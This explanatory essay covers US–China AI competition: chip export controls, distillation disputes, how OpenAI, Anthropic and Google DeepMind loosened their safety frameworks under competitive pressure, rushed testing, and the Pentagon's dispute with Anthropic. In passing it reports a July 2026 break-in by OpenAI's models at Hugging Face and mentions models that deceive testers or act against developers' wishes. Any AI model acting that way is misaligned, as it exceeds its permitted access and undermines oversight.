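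This reply shows that companies in the two countries compete commercially, but not that the Chinese government is racing for a decisive military advantage or would keep going whatever the United States did. Many arguments against American safety rules depend on that stronger claim. In late 2026, Chinese companies withheld some of their models' most dangerous capabilities while still trying to catch up, which is some evidence against it.

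## Chip export controls and the American lead

A country can stay ahead in AI by speeding up its own developers or by slowing its rivals. Export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools abroad, are the main way the United States tries to slow China. American officials tightened the controls between October 2022 and January 2025, loosened them over the following year, and tightened them again in November 2026.

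Some supporters argue that the controls also make AI safer, because a country with a long lead can delay a dangerous model while it works on the problem. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that a leader might use six months of a two-year lead this way. The current lead is roughly four to seven months, and a quarter of that would allow a delay of one to two months. No American law requires developers to use that time for safety.

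### Why the United States controls chips

Chips are easier to control than anything else a developer needs. China has skilled researchers, plenty of data and cheap electricity, and new algorithms spread quickly through published papers. But advanced chips come from a handful of companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Almost every advanced chip depends on some American design, software or equipment, so the United States claims authority even over sales between two foreign companies.

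Developers need chips to train models, serve customers and run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a shortage affects all three. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, whose executives often complain about a lack of chips, but it is hard to tell by how much. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022 but leads by only a few months. Either compute matters less than supporters of the controls believe, because better algorithms also drive much of the progress, or Chinese developers have found ways around the shortage.

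### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

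| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Blocked in October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Allowed at first because of its slower links; blocked in October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Halted in April 2025; allowed again in July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Blocked |

The Biden administration announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips. Links matter because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the computing power of its best chip at the time but slower links. In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that Anthropic had noticed "quite early" that developers could compensate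 for the slower links when training models. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that officials underestimated how much a buyer could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

BIS changed the limits in October 2023 to cover the H800 as well. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Amodei presumed had reached China before the change. The 2023 rule also required a licence to sell controlled chips to companies headquartered in China or their subsidiaries abroad. An update in December 2024 added 140 companies and organisations to the US government's trade blacklist, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

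The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips and restricted exports of the trained parameters of some advanced models. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Selling the H20 and H200

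Nvidia designed the H20 chip in response to the 2023 limits. It is slow at the calculations needed for training but has fast memory, which makes it useful for running a finished model. The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. The agreement did not make the chips less useful to Chinese developers or the Chinese military.

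Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Regulators questioned Nvidia about possible hidden backdoors in the chip, which Nvidia denied building, and urged large technology firms to use domestic chips.

President Trump nevertheless agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions a month later. BIS would consider an application if:

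- the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory could move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second
- the number sent to China was no more than half the number shipped to American customers
- the sales would not delay any American order
- an independent American laboratory tested the chips before export
- the buyer screened anyone using the chips remotely.

The government now took 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collected the money as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way to China.

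The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the chip sales as necessary for the "national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, the same goal the Biden administration had used to justify blocking them.

Few H200s reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was turning most deliveries away. American reluctance is a weaker explanation, because The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. In August, Beijing let in the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent, case by case, but most of the chips Washington allowed each company had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach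 China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported in November that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be 80,000 chips, about 40 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3, so even a brief period of sales can supply a great deal of compute.

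### Smuggled and rented chips

Some Chinese buyers obtain banned chips through intermediaries in other countries. Anthropic cites a case in which American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the controls were never really meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He thought they could stop it from getting a million, because a purchase approaching $100 billion is hard to hide.

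Renting chips abroad is easier than smuggling them. A Chinese company can train a model over the internet on chips in a Malaysian data centre, and until November 2026 this was often legal because the controls mainly covered the sale of chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. Although a customer keeps any model it has already trained, in 2025 Amodei considered renting a less urgent problem than ownership, because a supplier can cut off a customer immediately, while a company that owns chips can keep training new models.

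In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) power over remote access to advanced chips. The Senate had not passed the bill when BIS restricted chip rentals another way, through its interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million.

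That equals about 760 H200s. The cluster that trained V3 had a total TPP of about 32 million, so the rule would cover a company renting a similar one. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule's effect on Chinese models won't be visible for some time. BIS also introduced licence requirements for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that file reports.

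The new rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China (Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). If so, the government weakened its main tool for staying ahead because it wanted good trade relations.

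### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers can also save compute through distillation. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This avoids much of the trial and error that went into the original. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions, but copying a competitor's model this way without permission is disputed.

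Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' outputs. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). It is one, but that doesn't answer the accusation about fraudulent accounts. Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that the methods it complains of are illegal, which suggests that existing law is unclear.

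People also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The second view is more convincing. DeepSeek trained R1 partly by rewarding correct answers to problems it could check, a method that doesn't need another company's model. A developer can't distil a model it has no access to, so distillation helps a follower stay close more than it helps it overtake. Distillation still requires chips, which is why Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to reduce it as well.

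### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic argues that the American lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months if the government acts against smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation.

In the first scenario, the government has done all this and the American lead is still growing. China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies have time to write the rules for AI, and the United States has more leverage to persuade China to cooperate on safety.

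In the second scenario, the US government has loosened the export controls or left the gaps in them open. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Chinese companies sell cheap data centres and models across poorer countries. Anthropic warns that such a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate.

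The gap in the second scenario is about the size of today's, so Anthropic's warning about close races partly describes the present. Opponents of American safety laws already argue that China is only months behind. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the first scenario, which would leave it with weaker Chinese competitors.

### How much time would a lead buy?

Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China are evenly matched, both will keep pushing forward because AI is so valuable economically and militarily. He called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down "absolutely correct". A two-year lead, he said, would let the United States spend six months on safety and still be ahead.

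He prefers controls to simply accelerating because faster American progress leaves less time to be careful, while slowing China down lengthens the lead without reducing that time. He said that this "may be futile".

His example uses a quarter of the lead. A quarter of other leads gives the following delays, assuming American progress stops during the delay and Chinese progress continues.

| American lead | Delay | Lead afterwards |
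|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| 7 months | About 7 weeks | About 5 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 24 months | 6 months | 18 months |

A month or two could be enough to test a finished model thoroughly and repair particular faults, but it is probably too short to solve a research problem, such as how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers. The United States could delay for longer if it accepted a smaller lead, but stopping for the full four to seven months would leave the two countries level. Pauses also add up, so four separate one-month pauses would use up a four-month lead unless something else widened the gap.

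Reaching Anthropic's longer leads would require a large slowdown in Chinese progress relative to American progress. If the lead is six months, extending it to 12 months over two years would require Chinese developers to make only as much progress in that time as American developers make in 18 months. Extending it to 24 months would require them to make only six months' worth, a quarter of the American pace. A 12-month lead is plausible if the controls become much more effective, but so far they have achieved nothing close to the slowdown needed for a 24-month lead.

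The best evidence that a lead can improve safety comes from Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected partners so that they could repair their software first. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If an equally capable Chinese model had already been free to download, restricting Mythos Preview would have given defenders much less of a head start.

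### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Nvidia argues that every chip it doesn't sell in China creates demand for Huawei. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". On this view, if Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips and software, the United States keeps its influence over them and Chinese chipmakers have fewer customers to pay for their research.

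Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cost it $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That doesn't make the company wrong, and there is some evidence that pressure speeds up Chinese chipmaking. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made processor than the controls were supposed to allow.

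Beijing's support for domestic chips and its limits on imports undermine Nvidia's argument that selling to China will keep it dependent on American chips. China began its main programmes to build a domestic chip industry years before the 2022 controls, and when the United States offered the H200, China refused most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, explains the refusals as an attempt to create demand for Chinese chips.

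Amodei accepts that China will probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but he considers that almost irrelevant because he expects the critical period for AI to come by 2030 at the latest. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. If the most dangerous models arrive in the next few years, the controls restrict China when it matters most, but if they arrive in the late 2030s, the controls may by then have helped create a Chinese chip industry that the United States can't restrict.

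### Retaliation and hostility

Controls can also make the rivalry more hostile. In October 2025 China announced restrictions on rare earths, metals that many industries need. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China agreed to suspend them in exchange for the United States suspending for one year a rule that extends its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. China's foreign ministry called the November 2026 rule "typical economic coercion", and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

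A longer American lead does less for safety if the controls also make China more desperate to win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, the leader's safety depends on its lead divided by the enmity between the competitors, so controls that doubled both would leave safety unchanged. Nobody has measured how much Chinese attitudes have changed in response, but the controls have at least given Beijing a reason to suspect that American proposals for mutual restraint are meant to keep China behind.

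### Who would decide to slow down?

The most serious weakness in the argument is that the leading country may use its lead to go faster. A national lead also doesn't protect American companies from competition with each other.

Amodei answers that all the American companies can be "brought under the same law". No such federal law existed as of early December 2026, and Trump has treated the lead as a reason to keep going. Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 includes no period of slower development either.

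Chip controls could give the United States time for safety work, but only a binding rule or an agreement among American developers would ensure that they used the time for that purpose. American politicians who cite China's progress as a reason to support the controls often also cite it as a reason to oppose such a rule.

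## Developers' safety commitments under competition

No federal law specifies when American developers must hold back a model, so they decide largely under safety frameworks they write themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024. None of these frameworks treated a careless competitor as an ordinary reason for a developer to lower its own safeguards. By April 2025 all three developers had added wording that did, and in February 2026 Anthropic also withdrew its promise that it would pause regardless of what competitors were doing.

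The companies explain these changes partly by what other developers might do, so it is well documented that competition has influenced the wording of their commitments. There is less evidence that competition has shortened safety tests, and much of it comes from unnamed people. Some good practices have also spread between companies, though more because of government pressure than competition.

| Framework | Date | If safeguards aren't ready | If a competitor lacks comparable safeguards |
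|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| OpenAI beta | December 2023 | No release above medium risk; no further development above high risk | No provision |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | May 2024 | Put release or development on hold, or add further checks | No provision |
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | Restrict release and further training | May lower its required safeguards |
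| Google DeepMind 2.0 | February 2025 | May put release or development on hold | May adjust its recommended security levels |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | No release at High capability; no further development at Critical | May lower its requirements on three conditions |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | Must judge the remaining risk acceptable | May count other models' weak safeguards when judging its own risk |
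| Anthropic 3.4 | July 2026 | Would "strongly consider" pausing | Promises a delay only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are also careful |

### OpenAI's three conditions

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model's risk from low to critical, before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if the risk with safeguards was medium or lower, regardless of competitors' models.

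OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) changed how the company classifies its models. A model now has High capability if it could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It has Critical capability if it could create an unprecedented danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

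A new section on "marginal risk" covers competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that type of danger. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it must then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
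- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

If a competitor's model blocked 20% of dangerous biology requests and OpenAI's blocked 99%, OpenAI could let its rate fall to 50% and still be more protective than the competitor. Its main constraint would be the first condition, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

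OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's reckless release would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. A news report, *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), attributed the change to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new version was better organised and dealt better with models that act against their developers' wishes. But the critic said it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

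Two less noticed changes also gave OpenAI more freedom. Its internal safety group now considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions don't apply to that judgement. In 2023 OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its test results, but in 2025 it promised outside testing only where it considers this warranted and suitable testers are available.

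### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) organised its first policy around AI Safety Levels, which were based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models' capabilities advanced faster than the required safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. It told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that this promise was perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

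In a footnote to the 2023 policy, Anthropic rejected the excuse that other companies' models were already dangerous, because accepting it could cause a race to the bottom. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic reversed the footnote in the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in October 2024, and kept the new wording in the May 2025 edition. Under that wording, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's provision came six months before OpenAI's and was looser, because it could apply before the competitor had finished its model and did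 not require Anthropic to stay safer than the competitor. Anthropic's published summary of the October 2024 changes didn't mention the reversal.

Anthropic's promise to pause remained in force until 24 February 2026, when the company announced the third version of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused and the others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

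It replaced the general promise with three that depend on competitors:

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead,** it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **If all its competitors have strong safeguards,** it will delay its own highly capable models until it at least matches them.
- **If one competitor has a better safeguard** that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

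The promises to delay cover only models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. For a model that could help someone with basic training make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections but no longer promises to stop if those protections fail.

None of the three promises applies in a close race against a careless competitor. Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts the strongest pressure to cut safety under those same conditions. In late November 2026, Anthropic had no significant lead on public benchmarks because OpenAI had matched Anthropic's best model.

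Competition was Anthropic's main public explanation for changing its safety policy. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic acknowledges that it acted in anticipation, and that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue, has not yet arisen. It also had a technical reason, having found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid.

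### Did Anthropic break its word?

An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The employee conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

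Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a much older review of the earlier policy, argued that the policy never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic presented it misleadingly.

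Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so it revised the promise rather than violating it. But competitors have little reason to trust a promise that a developer can withdraw before it becomes burdensome, and an assurance game requires that trust.

The new policy does require more disclosure. Anthropic must publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreements with a report, and since April 2026 the trust that oversees the company has had to approve the reviewers. This should make it easier to see when Anthropic is taking a large risk, though the reviewers can't stop the company from taking it.

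### Google DeepMind's comparison with other models

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024, Google would put a model on hold or add further checks if the model approached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. The framework did not mention careless competitors.

In the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended how well developers should protect a dangerous model from theft, but warned that these recommendations would work only if the entire field followed them. The company said it might adjust them if its own model was no more capable than other widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe harm.

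Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) goes further by allowing Google to consider the safeguards on other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" if similar models have few safeguards. It may also consider its security adequate if it matches that of similar models. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't promise to announce such a decision or to stay safer than the competitor.

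Google raised its security standard in the same update. A review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the change but found the governance section thin and noted that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

### When a competitor's carelessness matters

Like DeepSeek's rule for releasing weights, the argument about marginal risk has some merit when applied to misuse, because attackers can use a less protected model instead.

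The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each uncontrolled system is a separate danger. If two developers each run an independent 3% risk of a disastrous accident, the chance of at least one accident is 5.9%, so the second developer adds almost as much risk as the first. Google's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists other models' safeguards as a factor in deciding whether to release a model that people could misuse, but not for a model that could automate AI research or act against its developers' wishes. OpenAI's provision does not make this distinction and also covers AI that improves itself.

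Even for misuse, the argument holds only if the competitor's model is equally useful to an attacker. It can also let the least careful developer lower everyone else's standard. OpenAI limits this effect by promising to stay safer than the competitor.

### Evidence of haste

The most serious report of rushed testing came from the Financial Times on 11 April 2025. The newspaper wrote that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, citing eight unnamed people familiar with the process. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. Some testers of the new o3 model were to have less than a week. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

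Two public documents partly support the report. METR wrote in April 2025 that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time before the model's release. OpenAI wrote in its framework, published that month, four days after the article, that it could now release better models "more often than ever" and needed tests that could keep up. Neither document shows that executives shortened the tests because of competitors. OpenAI attributed the faster releases to new reasoning methods that could improve a model with less training.

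Late disclosure is easier to establish because the dates are public. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, 22 days later, on 16 April. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card (its name for a similar document), saying it wasn't a frontier model, and xAI published its card for Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model. These cases show that the companies gave publication a low priority, but not that they skipped the tests.

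OpenAI's "code red" is good evidence that the company felt competitive pressure, but weak evidence that it reduced safety. In early December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman had told staff in an internal memo to focus on improving ChatGPT. Altman later discussed the code red publicly. The work he postponed was commercial, including advertising and AI agents for shopping and health. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, but said it had been working on the model for months.

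In 2026, more of the evidence came from named sources. That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The petition is strong evidence of how staff see the pressure, but it doesn't establish that any company cut a particular test.

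OpenAI's conduct that summer was mixed. Altman said the July break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training, which shows that a company can stop alone, at least briefly and after a serious accident. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still preparing, had hacking ability at the Critical level. OpenAI disclosed this within a day of reaching its conclusion, unlike the late model cards of 2025. Under the April 2025 framework, it would have to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. By November it had released both GPT-6 Astra and a successor, so any halt was short.

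### Is there a race to the top?

Competition can also raise standards, and this was part of the reason for founding Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media.

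Amodei knows the hiring process firsthand, but he also has an interest in the conclusion because it justifies Anthropic's decision to build frontier models. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

The frameworks show that companies copy each other. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI noted that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had influenced how it chose which dangers to track. Google cited both Anthropic and OpenAI in its first framework. These references don't show whether recruits influenced the copying.

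**Published frameworks** spread mainly after governments became interested in them. The idea came from METR in 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt it. The British government was promoting such policies before the Bletchley Park summit that November. OpenAI published its framework in December, and Google published one four days before the Seoul summit opened. METR later counted twelve developers with published frameworks, and most of the other nine published theirs after companies promised in Seoul to do so. Competition for staff may have influenced the early adopters, but the public promise and its deadline better explain why later developers published frameworks.

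**Model cards and system cards** were voluntary at first. Researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2018, and OpenAI published a detailed system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. That July, leading companies promised the White House that they would report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits. The lapses of 2025 showed that this promise was weak. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to publish such reports.

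**Outside testing** also started voluntarily. METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. Governments then set up testing institutes and persuaded companies to cooperate with them. The practice has spread, but developers still decide much of what testers can see and for how long.

Law has even led OpenAI to cover a risk it had dropped. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, a decision Mowshowitz criticised in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. In May 2026 it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it meets California's law and the EU's code of practice. The risks listed there include harmful manipulation, one of the four dangers in the EU code.

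Companies may copy weaker rules as well. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI added their provisions on careless competitors within six months of each other. Each had its own reasons, and there is no direct evidence of copying, but once one careful company has such a provision, adding one does little harm to the others' reputations. The practices that spread were mostly undemanding ones, such as publishing documents and giving testers access. Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise, which was to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

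Dave Karpf doubts that voluntary leadership can last. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but expects his proposals to be "subject to revision if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way". The history of the promise to pause supports Karpf's view. But several voluntary practices that Anthropic helped to spread later became law in California, which might have been harder to achieve if no company had tried them first.

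### How outsiders grade the developers

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the best-known grading of AI companies' safety practices. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Grades run from F (0 points) to A (4 points).

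| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) |
| Zhipu | F (0.62) | D (1.12) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D− (0.98) |

OpenAI and Google moved closer to Anthropic between the two editions, as one would expect in a race to the top. But five months is a short time, and a company can improve its grade by disclosing more without becoming safer. No company scored above a D in either edition for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The December grades came before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

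In a December 2025 study, SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Companies had therefore yet to copy many of their competitors' good practices, and copying all of them would still have left about half of the standard unmet.

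### Have companies kept their Seoul promises?

Twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments by the Paris summit in February 2025, the deadline for publishing their safety frameworks. Between May 2025 and February 2026, METR counted twelve that had published one, or about 60%. All five American frontier developers had done so, though xAI had only a draft at the deadline and finished it in August 2025. The companies without one included Mistral and Zhipu. California's law now requires the largest developers to have a framework, so they can't easily abandon the practice altogether in response to competition.

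Publishing a framework is the easiest commitment to check, and the promise to stop if a model's risks exceed the company's threshold is the hardest. That promise makes no exception for competition, and the later frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are hard to reconcile with its spirit. The frameworks may still comply with its wording, because a company could define its threshold in terms of the risk its model adds when other dangerous models already exist.

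## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Developers can also limit how customers use their models. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government blacklisted the company, and a few hours later OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

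Competition among American developers weakened Anthropic's position, because the Pentagon could buy models elsewhere. Rivalry with China is a weaker explanation for the blacklisting, since neither President Trump nor Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, mentioned it when they announced the ban.

### Google drops its weapons pledge

In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's part in a Pentagon project that used AI to help identify targets. Google left the project and published AI principles. It promised not to pursue weapons, or surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", according to Newsio (2025).

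Google removed both promises on 4 February 2025. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), the executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited "a global competition" for leadership in AI, but they did not show why it required the change. The promises hadn't stopped Google from training frontier models, and dropping them didn't improve those models. It did let Google bid for more military work, and in July the company won one of the Pentagon's four AI contracts. Competition for customers therefore explains the decision at least as well as competition between countries.

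### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

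In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record reveals little, but AI could combine millions of them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and a promise to obey the law would not prevent this.

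He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought current models made too many mistakes to choose and attack targets without a human. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them.

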